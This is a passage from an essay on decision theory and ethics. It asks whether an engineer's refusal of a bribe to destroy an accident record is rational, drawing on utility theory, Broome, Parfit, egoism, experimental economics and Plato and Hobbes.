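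|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50,000 | 20% |
| 30,000 | +20,000 | 14% |
| 50,000 | 0 | 10% |
| 80,000 | −30,000 | 4% |
| 100,000 | −50,000 | 0% |

If m is more than 100,000, she does best to refuse even when she is certain that nobody will ever find out.

An outcome can include how it came about, so m can be a consequence of accepting the bribe even if what troubles her is the act itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that an act involves lying can be a feature of every outcome the act might lead to, and we can distinguish a person's own lies from those of others. In the same way, "I have $100,000 and I destroyed the record" is a different outcome from both "I have $100,000" and "I have $100,000 and a colleague destroyed the record". Philosophers call representing theories of moral duty in this way "consequentializing". Amartya Sen disagrees about some acts of principle,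 because he thinks commitment can lead people to choose against their own preferences.

The cost may differ between the two outcomes. Perhaps she minds concealment only if it succeeds, because exposure would at least let the families learn the truth. Then she has a 90% chance of bearing the cost, and refusing maximises her expected utility when that cost is more than about $55,600.

### What her refusal reveals

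If the assumptions hold, her refusal shows that m is at least 50,000. To find out how much larger it is, we would have to see other choices. If she refused $100,000 but accepted $200,000 on the same terms, m would be between 50,000 and 140,000, since the larger bribe is worth 0.9 × 200,000 − 0.1 × 400,000 = 140,000 to someone who cares only about money.

If we drop the assumption that her utility is linear in money, her refusal doesn't show that m is greater than zero either. Many people mind losing money more than they like gaining it. If every dollar lost mattered to her more than 2.25 times as much as a dollar gained, she would turn down the bribe even if she had no moral objection to it. An observer could test this by offering her a lawful gamble with the same odds and sums. If she takes the gamble but refuses the bribe, something besides the money must be involved.

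The number m covers whatever makes her averse to taking part, which may not be moral. It might be a sense of duty, the thought of facing the families, or a wish to see her manager punished. Two engineers could have the same m for different reasons, and we cannot tell from the numbers whether they feel equally strongly. Two people can have identical preferences over every option even if the options range from torment to delight for one and from bad to quite bad for the other.

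We assigned m a value above 50,000 because the engineer refused, so that value can't explain her refusal. To find out why she refused, or whether her reasons were good, we have to look at what m stands for.

### Whether any choice could be irrational

The freedom to put anything into a utility function has a drawback. Suppose the engineer turns down $100,000 for her silence and a month later takes $20,000 for overtime. Assume for simplicity that she runs no risk of exposure and does not mind the extra work. If we describe the outcomes as sums of money, she has ranked $0 above $100,000 and $20,000 above $0. Presumably she would also choose a $100,000 bonus over a $20,000 one, which would make her preferences circular.

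Nobody would describe her choices that way. She turned down "$100,000 for hiding a crime" and accepted "$20,000 for overtime", and once we describe the outcomes fully, her preferences are no longer circular. But anyone can use the same method. People who seem to violate independence in Allais's example can say that winning nothing is worse when they could have had $2,400 for certain, because they would regret their choice. Winning nothing then counts as two different outcomes, and they haven't violated independence. If we can explain away every apparent inconsistency this way, no choice can be irrational, and nobody could fail to follow the advice to "maximise your utility".

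John Broome made this into an argument against a view of rationality in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). For Broome, a Humean believes that no preference is irrational on its own. Extreme Humeans stop there, while moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, either because a person's preferences about means do not match her preferences about ends or because they violate a consistency requirement such as transitivity. Someone who defends the engineer's refusal using only the utility axioms is a moderate Humean.

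Broome gives the example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences run in a circle, yet his explanation makes sense. We can remove the circle by counting "staying at home when he could have gone to Rome" and "staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering" as different outcomes, and ranking the first highest and the second lowest.

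This method works for any circle of preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can always distinguish "A when the alternative was B" from "A when the alternative was C". To keep transitivity from being empty, Broome says, we have to limit when outcomes count as different. He suggests counting them as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we could distinguish outcomes as finely as we like but say that rationality sometimes requires people to be indifferent between them. Either way, we would have to say that certain preferences are irrational in themselves, which a Humean denies. He concludes that a moderate Humean must either become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

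The engineer's defence is compatible with Broome's limit. Most people would agree that it is rational to care whether $100,000 came from hiding the cause of a fatal accident or from working late. A critic who wants to describe both outcomes as "$100,000" has the harder task of showing that rationality requires her to be indifferent between them. But if Broome is right, her defence relies not only on consistency but also on the judgment that a person may reasonably care about complicity.

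The philosopher James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean position with a further test. Maurice prefers the mountains to staying at home because staying would be cowardly, so Dreier asks what he would prefer if staying were not cowardly. Maurice can never face that choice, because the mountains would have to be both on offer and not on offer, but he can imagine it. If he would then rather stay at home, his preferences are consistent. If removing the cowardice makes no difference to his preference, his explanation was an excuse and his preferences are irrational.

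Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that someone could fail this test and still be rational. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same circle of preferences because she loves skiing, loves Rome even more, and feels homesick in Rome whenever she knows she could have stayed at home. Her preferences are circular for reasons that have nothing to do with the mountains, so Dreier's question about cowardice is the wrong one to ask her.

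His own reply to Broome is that decision theorists always assume that the description of a choice already includes everything the person cares about. Maurice may describe his options with or without the cowardice, but he cannot claim that both descriptions are complete. Once he settles on one, his preferences either satisfy transitivity or violate it. Mamou thinks philosophers still need to develop a separate theory of which description Maurice ought to settle on. On this view, Broome has only pointed out a question that the axioms were never meant to answer, and has not refuted moderate Humeans.

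Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, thinks that neither reply works. His example is Herb, who is buying shares and wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. Herb can easily have the imaginary preferences that Dreier's test requires. He also satisfies Mamou's assumption, since the alternative matters so much to him that it belongs in a complete description of the outcome. Filipović argues that if a person's own concerns decide which outcomes are different, hardly any preferences will be irrational, and that if something else decides, rationality is more than consistency.

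A moderate Humean could also fault Herb for having preferences about means that do not match his end. Herb wants only a high return, and the shares he turned down do not affect the return on the shares he bought. But this complaint would fail if Herb disliked certain pairings for their own sake.

Broome's limit also has a difficulty, because it is often unclear which differences make a preference rational. In one of Filipović's variations, Maurice would feel silly if he turned down the mountains and then spent the evening watching a documentary about them. To know whether the silliness matters, we need to know whether it makes staying at home worse, but to know that, we apparently need to know already whether he may rationally treat it as a difference. Filipović proposes that we stop dividing outcomes so finely and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold in some domains and not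 in others. Transitivity could then apply to Herb's shares but not to Maurice's holidays.

Another response is to accept that the axioms exclude no choices and use them only to organise a person's beliefs and desires. This may satisfy economists and psychologists, but it could not satisfy a critic of the engineer, because none of her choices could violate the axioms. Franz Dietrich and Christian List instead represent preferences as depending on the properties a person sees in each option. A theorist who thinks some properties should not count then has to say which ones.

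The essay *Rational choice* uses a different test, by which a person's choices are irrational if some series of decisions could lead her to an outcome she would not have picked from all those available at the start. For example, someone wants exactly one glass of wine this evening but always takes another when offered it. If she accepts the first glass she ends up with two, and if she refuses it she has none. She can see for herself that her choices defeat her purpose. An engineer who wanted above all to keep the record intact, but could never turn down the next small favour, might fail in the same way. This test counts some circular preferences as rational, so it is less demanding than the usual axioms, though it still rules out some choices. But it starts with a fixed list of outcomes, so we would still have to decide what belongs on the list.

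None of these replies makes the engineer's single refusal irrational. The dispute is about whether calling it "utility-maximising" counts in its favour, and it counts for little if the utility function is made up afterwards to fit what she did. The claim has more content if we decide in advance what the function may contain and then check whether it fits many choices. Suppose she refuses $100,000 at a 10% risk of exposure but accepts $80,000 at a 15% risk, with the same penalty and the same record. No fixed value of m fits both choices, because the refusal requires m to be at least 50,000 and the acceptance requires it to be at most 8,000.

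### An experiment on consistent giving

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, similarly tested whether people who give money away have consistent preferences about giving. GARP, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, is a test of whether any ordinary utility function could have produced a person's choices.

They recruited 176 students from economics courses and had each of them divide tokens with an anonymous stranger. The amount a student had to give up to benefit the stranger varied between decisions. In one, she had 40 tokens, each worth three points if she kept it and one point if she passed it on, so she gave up three points for every point the stranger received. In another, the values were reversed. Each point was worth ten cents. Most students made eight such decisions, and those in the last session made eleven. The experimenters then picked one decision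 at random and paid out accordingly.

A hypothetical student with 60 tokens to keep or pass to a stranger shows how choices can fail the test. When a kept token is worth two points and a passed token one, she chooses 20 points for herself and 50 for the stranger. When the values are reversed, she chooses 50 for herself and 20 for the stranger. Each time, she rejects the division she chooses the other time, even though it would leave her with 15 tokens to spare. Her choices cannot both maximise any utility function that depends only on the two payoffs and rises when either of them does.

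Only 18 of the 176 students, about 10%, violated the axiom. Most of those violations were so slight that a tiny change in one choice would have removed them, and only three students had serious ones. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random, 78% violated the axiom over eight decisions and 95% over eleven, so the test was not easy to pass. They also note that a much larger share of subjects failed in some earlier experiments with ordinary consumer goods, although those experiments involved more kinds of goods.

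The students were consistent in very different ways. Forty of them, or 23%, kept everything. Another 25 always divided the money equally, and 11 gave each batch of tokens to whichever person would get more points from it. The rest fell somewhere in between. Andreoni and Miller fitted utility functions to these choices and used them to estimate how people would behave in a separate experiment, a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player gains by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The functions implied that between 6% and 22% of choices would be cooperative, and the actual figure was 20%. So the functions had some predictive value beyond the choices they were fitted to.

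In the last session, the experimenters also looked for spite. Each of the 34 students was given a fixed division of tokens and chose how much each token would be worth, from zero to ten cents. Reducing the value could only make both people poorer. Eight students did it at least once, mostly when the stranger had more tokens than they did. A more permissive kind of utility function could still represent the choices of four of the eight, but not those of the other four.

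Andreoni and Miller concluded that altruism is rational in the economist's sense, meaning that people's altruistic choices are consistent. Eckel (2021) reviews the experiment and its influence in *Giving according to GARP*, and concludes that people respond to the price of giving, and to how much they have to give, much as they do when they buy things. These results undermine the idea that anyone who passes up money must be confused. But the stakes were small, with students in the earlier sessions earning an average of $9.60, and nobody had to do anything wrong to get the money. A person might trade her own dollars for a stranger's at a steady rate without having any rate at which she would trade complicity in a crime for dollars.

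### Utility functions with a moral term

Andreoni and Miller's utility functions included only the two people's payoffs, but some economists add a term for morality itself. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) does this for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones and so, like the engineer, turn down money.

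In the model, a player's utility has four parts:

u = (1 − κ) × own payoff − α × shortfall − β × lead + κ × own payoff if the other player acted the same way

The shortfall is how much better the other player does, and the lead is how much worse the other player does. So α measures spite or envy, and β measures discomfort at being ahead. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the player gives to the question "What if everyone acted as I do?" Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe present this as a version of Kant's principle that one should act only on maxims one could will as universal laws, though they accept that there is more to morality.

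Players in the model choose both an offer and the lowest offer they would accept before they know which role they will have. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe prove that a player will reject some positive offers if and only if α, the weight on spite, is greater than zero. Moral concern alone therefore never makes a player turn down money, but when spite is small, a larger κ, the weight on moral concern, makes players both offer more and insist on more. The researchers also estimated these weights from people's choices in an earlier experiment and found two types who would reject low offers. One type would give nothing in the dictator game, and the other would give away a substantial share. The model produced less giving and less rejection than other studies found, so the researchers treat this result as a broad pattern, not an exact forecast.

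The distinction matters for the engineer because we could easily mistake a refusal for a moral one. If she would happily have taken money to hide a friend's crime, her m has more to do with her manager than with the people who died.

The model also lets us say where a moral cost might come from. Ignore α and β, and suppose that she would lose H dollars, on average, if everybody in her position hid faked inspections, because she would have to live among unsafe machines and buildings. Then:

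EU(accept) = (1 − κ) × 50,000 + κ × (50,000 − H) = 50,000 − κH

So m equals κ × H. If κ were 0.2, she would refuse whenever H was more than $250,000. We could estimate κ from her choices in other situations and then check whether it fits her choice here, so this m could turn out to be wrong, unlike one we infer from her refusal.

However, the moral term in the model is still a sum of money that would go to her. If she were about to retire far from any machine her colleagues inspect, H would be close to zero, and so would m. Yet she might be just as sure that she must not destroy the record. A utility function can represent that conviction too, but only if we add a separate penalty for destroying the record.

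## Self-interest as the standard of rationality

A utility function can represent any motive, including a wish to avoid helping to conceal a crime, so it cannot show that the engineer should have put her own interests first. A critic who thinks she should have is relying on rational egoism, which supplies the goal missing from the question about the bribe. On this view, the rational act is the one that makes her own life go best, whatever she wants.

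### Strong and weak versions

The strong version of rational egoism holds that pursuing what is best for oneself is always rational and failing to pursue it never is. Kurt Baier stated it this way in 1991, according to course notes hosted by Achieving the Dream, an American community college organisation. The weak version makes only the first claim, so doing something else may be rational too.

If accepting the bribe would be best for the engineer, strong egoism implies that refusing it is irrational. Weak egoism implies only that accepting it is rationally permissible, so a critic who can defend only the weak version cannot conclude that she was irrational to refuse.

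Even on the strong version, her refusal is irrational only if accepting is best for her, and the average gain of $50,000 does not establish that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes accounts on which self-interest consists in satisfying one's desires, usually only desires about oneself, from accounts on which some things, such as knowledge or virtue, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. If virtue is good for her, a bribe that nobody ever discovers could still make her life worse. To see what egoism implies when honesty is against a person's interest, let us assume that accepting would make her life go better as a whole, after allowing for any guilt or fear.

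Strong egoism is also more radical than it first appears, because it implies that only the engineer's own interest gives her reasons. The philosopher A. C. Ewing pointed out that, for an egoist, the fact that a child will otherwise drown is not in itself a reason to save the child. Likewise, the deaths in the accident would give the engineer no reason to keep the record unless they affected her own life. Someone could think she was foolish to pass up the money and still believe that the deaths gave her some reason to refuse it.

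### Whether she was being selfish anyway

Rational egoism is about what people ought to do, whereas psychological egoism holds that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* describes psychological egoism as an empirical claim about people's actual motives.

People often explain a refusal like the engineer's by psychological egoism, the view that everyone always acts out of self-interest. They may say that she refused only because she would have felt terrible otherwise. This is an odd way to support the charge of irrationality, because if it were true, she would have been pursuing her own interest as she saw it, and a critic could say at most that she had misjudged what would make her happy.

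The classic reply comes from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English bishop. He argued that people get satisfaction from things only because they already want something other than satisfaction. A person who did not care about playing hockey would not enjoy a game. Similarly, refusing spares the engineer guilt only because she already minds hiding how people died.

A psychological egoist can accept that the woman who refuses the bribe must want something besides a good feeling, but say that what she wants still concerns only herself. Perhaps she likes being someone who can't be bribed, just as some people help others because they enjoy the power. Butler's argument does not rule this out, but it does show that feeling better afterwards is no evidence of a selfish motive, since she would also feel better if she cared about the dead.

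Some people say instead that the engineer must have been selfish because she did what she most wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others with one who pushes somebody else onto it. Each does what he most wants, so this definition makes them equally selfish, and the word no longer distinguishes them. The definition also makes strong egoism useless to the critic, because if whatever the engineer most wants is in her interest, and she most wants to refuse, then refusing serves her interest.

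The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested psychological egoism. They found that people who feel more empathy for someone help more, and then checked whether selfish motives could explain the extra help.

| Possible selfish motive | What the researchers did or measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Ending one's own distress | Gave people an easy way to end it without helping | People with high empathy helped just as much |
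| Avoiding punishment by others | Let people believe their choice would be secret | They helped just as much |
| Avoiding guilt | Told people that few others had volunteered, so that they would expect to feel less guilty | They helped just as much |
| Feeling pleased with oneself | Measured people's moods | Moods depended on whether the person still needed help, not on who gave it |

The results are not conclusive, because participants may not have believed that leaving the room would end their distress. The experiments also concerned helping, not turning down money, and the engineer may act from duty without feeling much empathy. Still, the results make it hard to insist that her refusal must have a selfish motive.

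The philosopher Gregory Kavka suggested a more modest view, "predominant egoism", which holds that people rarely act unselfishly, and then mostly when the sacrifice is small and the benefit to others is large, or when it helps their friends, family or favourite causes. This seems plausible, and it might make the engineer unusual, but it does not make her irrational.

### Parfit's first argument

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known attack on strong egoism, which he calls the Self-interest Theory. He contrasts it with morality and with the present-aim theory, according to which people have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the aims they have now.

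Parfit prefers a "critical" version of the present-aim theory, which excludes desires that are irrational in themselves. Unlike Hume, he thinks such desires are possible. He imagines a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, although he knows the agony will hurt just as much when it comes. He has no false beliefs, yet Parfit considers him irrational, because the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

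His first argument against egoism runs as follows:

1. Suppose that someone knows the facts, is thinking clearly, and wants above all to fulfil a certain desire. If that desire is not irrational, and is no less rational than the desire that her own life should go as well as possible, then it is rational for her to fulfil it.
2. The desire to do what is in other people's interests, when that is admirable or a duty, is no less rational than the desire that one's own life should go as well as possible.
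3. Some people who know the facts and are thinking clearly want above all to act on this desire, even when it will be worse for them.
4. Therefore it can be rational to do what one knows will be worse for oneself, and strong egoism is false.

Parfit imagines choosing a painful death to save several other people. He stipulates that if he had let them die, he would have felt no remorse and the rest of his life would have been well worth living. The sacrifice is therefore bad for him, but he cares more about their survival than his own.

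An egoist might object that egoism is a theory about acts, so she doesn't have to call anyone's desires irrational. Parfit replies that if the desire is just as rational as self-interest, it is hard to see why acting on it would be irrational. The egoist therefore has to reject the second premise and claim that it is irrational to care as much about anything else as about one's own interest. Besides altruism, this would condemn the desires of the artists and scientists Parfit mentions, who want above all to produce a masterpiece or make a fundamental discovery.

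Parfit admits that he has not proved the second premise and that the argument is not decisive. But the premise is very plausible, and the engineer gives up far less than the person in his example. If it is rational to die for strangers, it is hard to see how it could be irrational to give up $100,000 so that bereaved families can learn the truth. The second premise would not cover an engineer whose refusal helped nobody, but Parfit's reasoning would still apply to her if her wish to have no part in the concealment were at least as rational as self-interest.

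### Why egoism can be attacked from both sides

Parfit also argues that egoism is an unstable compromise between its rivals.

| Theory | Must she give everyone's interests equal weight? | Must she give all times in her life equal weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial morality | Yes | Yes |
| Rational egoism | No | Yes |
| Present-aim theory | No | No |

According to rational egoism, the engineer can favour herself over the bereaved families, but she cannot favour the things she cares about at forty over those she will care about at seventy. Parfit's objection is that any reason for allowing one kind of favouritism seems to allow the other:

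1. Either a reason can apply to one person without applying to everyone, or it cannot.
2. If it cannot, then everyone has the same reason to promote the engineer's interests as she does, and she has as much reason to promote theirs. Egoism then gives way to impartial morality.
3. If it can, then a reason can also apply to a person at one time without applying to her at other times. A person who is deciding what to do asks "What should *I* do *now*?", and it would be arbitrary to give special importance to "I" but not to "now".
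4. In that case, the fact that she will have a reason to want the money at seventy does not show that she has that reason at forty.
5. So the egoist must either accept that other people's interests matter as much as her own or give up the argument that reasons extend over a person's whole life.

*Rationality and Time* (Parfit, 1984) applies this to pain. Parfit imagines Proximus, who cares more about the near future and often postpones a pain knowing that this will make it much worse. An egoist would like to tell Proximus that a later pain is no less painful. But another person's pain is no less painful either. If the egoist replies that another person's pain does not hurt *her*, she is only pointing out that it belongs to someone else. This shows that the difference between people is not the same as the difference between times, but it does not show that only one of them matters.

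Parfit also suggests that the timing of pain may matter. He imagines waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, both without anaesthetic. Most of us would hope to have had the ten-hour operation, because the pain would be over. If that preference is not irrational, an egoist cannot simply assume that we should care equally about pain whenever it occurs.

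### The egoist's best reply

Parfit offers the egoist a reply, which he admits has some force. Every future time will be "now" for the engineer when it arrives, but no other person will ever be "me" for her. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, discusses a similar traditional defence based on compensation. If she has unpleasant dental treatment now to avoid worse pain later, she both suffers the discomfort and gets the benefit. If she gives up $100,000 for the bereaved, other people benefit and she gets nothing back.

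Robert Nozick used this point against utilitarianism, the moral theory that we should bring about the greatest total welfare. He objected that a person we sacrifice for others has only one life and gains nothing that makes up for the loss. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century philosopher who thought reason might be unable to settle conflicts between duty and self-interest, also called the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental". But utilitarians accept that people are distinct too, so an egoist still has to explain why it follows that each person should promote only her own good.

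The compensation argument may show that Proximus is irrational, and that the engineer should save for a pension she does not yet care about, but it doesn't show that she is irrational to refuse the bribe. Because nobody will compensate her, refusing is a real sacrifice, and the question was whether making one can be rational. As Parfit points out, we can accept that people should care equally about every part of their own future without accepting that they should care about their own future more than anything else.

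An egoist might say that it is irrational to do what you know you will regret. Parfit answers that people who knowingly act against their own interests often won't regret it, since they did it for something they cared about more. When they do regret it, this may only show that they have changed. He describes borrowing a large sum to help people in great distress, then meeting another group, no worse off, whom he would now rather help but cannot. He regrets the loan, but it was rational when he took it. If the engineer wishes at seventy that she had taken the money, her refusal could also have been rational when she made it.

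Another way to defend egoism is to question whether the egoist needs an argument at all. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?*, does not find egoism plausible, but he sees no reason why people who do should have to justify treating differences between persons as more important than differences between times. He observes that Parfit also gives no argument for treating pain as important in a way that the smell of eucalyptus is not, and in both cases we are relying on intuition.

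This seems a fair criticism of the claim that egoism is unstable, but it does not help much against Parfit's first argument, which depends on intuitions about cases in which egoism looks least plausible. Egoists can point out that we rarely ask "Why does that matter?" when someone says she acted because it would make her better off, but we also rarely ask it when someone says she acted because people had died.

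Parfit thinks we should reject egoism entirely. He also considers a weaker conclusion, that when self-interest conflicts with our present aims, it is rational to follow either. Even on this weaker view, the engineer could rationally refuse the bribe if that was what she most wanted.

### Gert's rule about harm

Bernard Gert's account preserves something of egoism, because people need an adequate reason to harm themselves, though helping or protecting others can be one.

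In the case as described, refusing costs the engineer only the bribe, so she may not need a reason. If her employer threatened to sack her unless she destroyed the record, refusing would harm her, and she would need one. It would then be irrational to refuse because the request came on a Tuesday, but not to refuse in order to protect other people from unsafe machines, provided that a significant number of otherwise rational people considered that an adequate reason.

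Accepting the bribe also needs a reason on this account, because it gives her a 10% chance of losing $400,000. Many people would probably consider $100,000 an adequate reason to take that chance. The harm to the families would not make accepting irrational, because only harm to the person who acts can do that. So Gert's rule probably permits both choices, although accepting needs more justification than refusing because of the risk.

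### Why "rational" is so easily heard as "selfish"

Gentzler says in *How Should I Be?* that rational egoism appeals to many ordinary people but has fallen out of favour among philosophers as a complete account of reasons for action. Parfit suggests two explanations for its appeal. First, people have taught it for more than two thousand years, and Christian writers had no reason to question it, because if wrongdoers go to hell, doing wrong is never in anyone's interest. Second, it seems most plausible when a choice affects only the chooser. Someone who goes to the dentist is doing what is best both for herself and for everyone concerned, so we may credit egoism with a judgment that impartial morality would also support.

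The way people use the word "rational" may be another explanation. Grossmann and colleagues' participants described rational people as logical and unemotional, and reasonable people as kind and fair. The researchers also looked at the 100 nouns that most often follow "rational" and the 100 that most often follow "reasonable" in more than five billion words of online news. Coders who did not know the hypothesis judged whether each noun concerned an individual's attributes or benefits, such as "self", or circumstances and other people, such as "precaution".

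| | After "rational" | After "reasonable" |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns about the individual | 33% | 6% |
| Nouns about circumstances or other people | 4% | 40% |

The researchers found similar patterns in US Supreme Court opinions and in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian texts.

Participants expected rational people to share less with a stranger in the Dictator Game than reasonable people would, and to take 12% more in a game about a shared resource. When the researchers repeated the Dictator Game study in Pakistan, participants again expected reasonable people to share more. The difference was clearest among street merchants and villagers who lived mostly by barter. It was smaller, and not statistically significant, among bank employees.

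The words "rational" and "reasonable" can influence behaviour slightly. In one experiment, 1,116 people recalled a time when they had acted either rationally or reasonably and then played the Dictator Game. Those who had recalled a rational action offered $3.96 on average, and the others offered $4.28.

Yet many participants did not expect a rational person to be purely self-interested. In the prisoner's dilemma, 190 of 387 participants expected a rational person to cooperate, even though not cooperating gives a higher payoff, and 303 expected a reasonable person to cooperate.

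### What the 2025 studies changed

These results left open whether people see reasonableness as good-hearted intuition and only rationality as careful deliberation. In *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues (2025) studied more than 2,100 English speakers and 697 Mandarin speakers in China, and found that people see both as careful deliberation. The English speakers also rated both rational and reasonable people as unselfish, though they rated reasonable people as less selfish.

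The researchers concluded that the distinction between "rational" and "reasonable" is broader than self-interest versus fairness. People associate "rational" with applying fixed rules and "reasonable" with weighing the details of a situation. Participants preferred a rational army captain, chief executive or maths teacher, but a reasonable parent, school principal or romantic partner.

In another study, participants chose between job candidates who applied the same rules to every case and candidates who adapted to circumstances. They were much more likely to choose the adaptable candidate when asked to hire a reasonable person than when asked to hire a rational one. They also expected a reasonable person to group abstract shapes by overall resemblance slightly more often, and a rational person to group them by a single shared feature more often. This effect was small among English speakers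 and larger among Mandarin speakers.

The Mandarin speakers also answered questions about the Dictator Game, this time with 100 units of currency. On average, they expected a reasonable person to give 46 and a rational person to give 29, and said they would give 35 themselves. They again expected the rational person to be less generous, but someone who cared only about her own money would have given nothing.

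If people link "rational" with getting more money, they may call the engineer's refusal irrational, but if they link it with following a rule consistently, they may say that someone who never helps to conceal a crime, however good the odds, is very rational. None of these studies asked about bribes, so we don't know which association would be stronger.

We can use evidence of this kind to infer what the engineer's colleague probably means. If "irrational" only means that she passed up money, she can agree and ask why that is a criticism. The evidence also undermines the claim that in ordinary language "rational" just means "self-interested", because people expect rational people to share and often to cooperate.

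But it cannot show whether strong egoism is true. If English speakers began to use "rational" only for profitable choices, the engineer would have the same reasons to keep the record as before. We would just need another word to ask whether those reasons were good enough.

Gert's account is a partial exception, because on it, whether a reason is adequate depends on what otherwise rational people think. A survey could therefore help to show whether the engineer would be irrational to give up her job to keep the record. But researchers would have to ask whether the deaths were a good enough reason to accept that loss, not how much a "rational" person would share with a stranger.

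## Whether refusing serves self-interest after all

Under strong egoism, the engineer's refusal is irrational only if accepting the bribe would have been better for her. Someone defending her can therefore accept the egoist's standard and argue that accepting would not have been better. Philosophers since Plato have tried to show that honesty benefits the honest person, some of them even in cases where dishonesty would never be discovered.

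### What the $50,000 leaves out

The average gain of $50,000 is based on a 10% chance of exposure, and it falls to zero if the chance is really 20%. The briber is one person who could expose her. Once she has destroyed the record, exposure would turn her gain of $100,000 into a loss of $400,000, so paying any demand below $500,000 would leave her better off than being exposed. If there is a further 10% chance that the briber will come back and demand close to that limit, her average gain falls to about zero. A briber who reports her also has to admit to the bribe, which weakens the threat, but it will still frighten her if she has more to lose than the briber does.

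She may also lose people's trust. Engineers earn their living partly by signing statements that other people can't check, and anyone who learns that she took a bribe over one record will doubt the rest. Even if no one else finds out, her manager and the briber will know that she can be bribed.

An egoist who weighs these disadvantages might well advise her to refuse, but a large enough bribe would reverse that advice.

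### Offers that look too generous

Many people suspect a hidden problem when an offer is too generous. Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray (2024), in *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*, report ten experiments with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran. In one, a research assistant offered cookies to strangers on a university campus. When he offered no money, 39.4% ate one. When he offered to pay them $2 to eat one, 20.5% did, and many who declined said they thought something was wrong with the cookies.

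The other experiments described imaginary situations. In one, people read an advertisement for a construction job that normally paid $15 an hour, with the offered wage set at random between $5 and $960. They became more willing to take the job as the wage rose to $35, and less willing after that. On a scale from −10 to +10, their average willingness was 4.09 at $15 an hour and 0.58 at $960. They suspected a scam, a war zone or illegal work. Iranian participants reacted similarly to a cleaning job.

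The researchers call these imagined drawbacks "phantom costs" and found that an explanation reduces them. Participants were wary of a $15 flight when the alternatives cost $235 and $275. They were less wary if they learned that the cheap airline had small, uncomfortable seats, because bad seats were better than what they would otherwise have imagined. Vonasch and colleagues consider this suspicion reasonable, since it protects people from scams.

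The briber's motive is obvious, but an offer of $100,000 is still evidence about the risk. If one record is worth that much to somebody, investigators may be likely to come looking for it, and the engineer should ask whether 10% is too low an estimate. In the case as described, her evidence, including the offer, supports that figure. So suspicion may explain why many real people would turn down such a bribe, but it gives her no further reason to. We could test whether suspicion was her motive by offering her a convincing guarantee of secrecy. If she then accepted, she had refused because of the risk, not because she objected to concealing the crime.

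### The ring of Gyges

An argument in Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, removes the risk altogether. Plato gives it to a character called Glaucon, and Davis (2017) sets it out in *Cooperative Capital Contractarianism*. Glaucon says that people would most like to wrong others without being wronged, and would least like to be wronged without being able to retaliate. Most people can't secure the first, he says, so they agree that nobody will wrong anybody, and they call this compromise justice.

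Glaucon then tells the story of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man with such a ring would do the same things as an unjust one. He also compares an unjust man whom everybody believes to be just with a just man whom everybody believes to be unjust and who is tortured for it. He challenges Socrates to show that the just man has the better life.

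In the *Republic*, Socrates answers that justice is a kind of health, in which reason governs a person's temper and appetites. He thinks an unjust person has a disordered soul, which no amount of money can make up for. He also argues that a wrongdoer who escapes detection is worse off than one who is caught, because punishment might have tamed the part of him that went wrong. If Socrates is right, the 90% chance that nobody will find out gives the engineer no reason to take the bribe.

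This answer meets Glaucon's challenge only if inner order is worth more than $100,000 and rules out taking the bribe. An egoist who thinks that a good life consists in pleasure, or in getting what one wants, will reject the first claim. Even someone who values inner order may doubt the second, since a calm, self-disciplined engineer could accept the money after careful thought and save it for her old age, with her appetites entirely under control. Socrates needs to show that concealing the crime is contrary to reason, which is the point in dispute.

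### Hobbes's Foole

Thomas Hobbes takes up a similar challenge in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651). He discusses covenants, which are agreements that one party has to carry out later. Davis gives the example of two farmers, George and Selma. George helps Selma with her harvest, and she promises to help with his, which comes later. When his crops are ready, she has already had his help and has nothing to gain from spending a few days helping him.

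Hobbes's "Foole" agrees that people should make covenants but asks why it would be against reason to break one when breaking it benefits him. Hobbes first replies that we must judge an act by what the person could foresee, so someone who does something likely to ruin him acts unreasonably even if he gets lucky. He then argues that people need allies to survive where no government protects them. A man who thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can stay among them only if they misjudge him, which he cannot reasonably count on.

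The reply is strong where expulsion means death and nobody can predict other people's mistakes. But the engineer's worst outcome is a loss of $400,000, which the calculation already includes, and she can foresee a 90% chance that people will remain mistaken.

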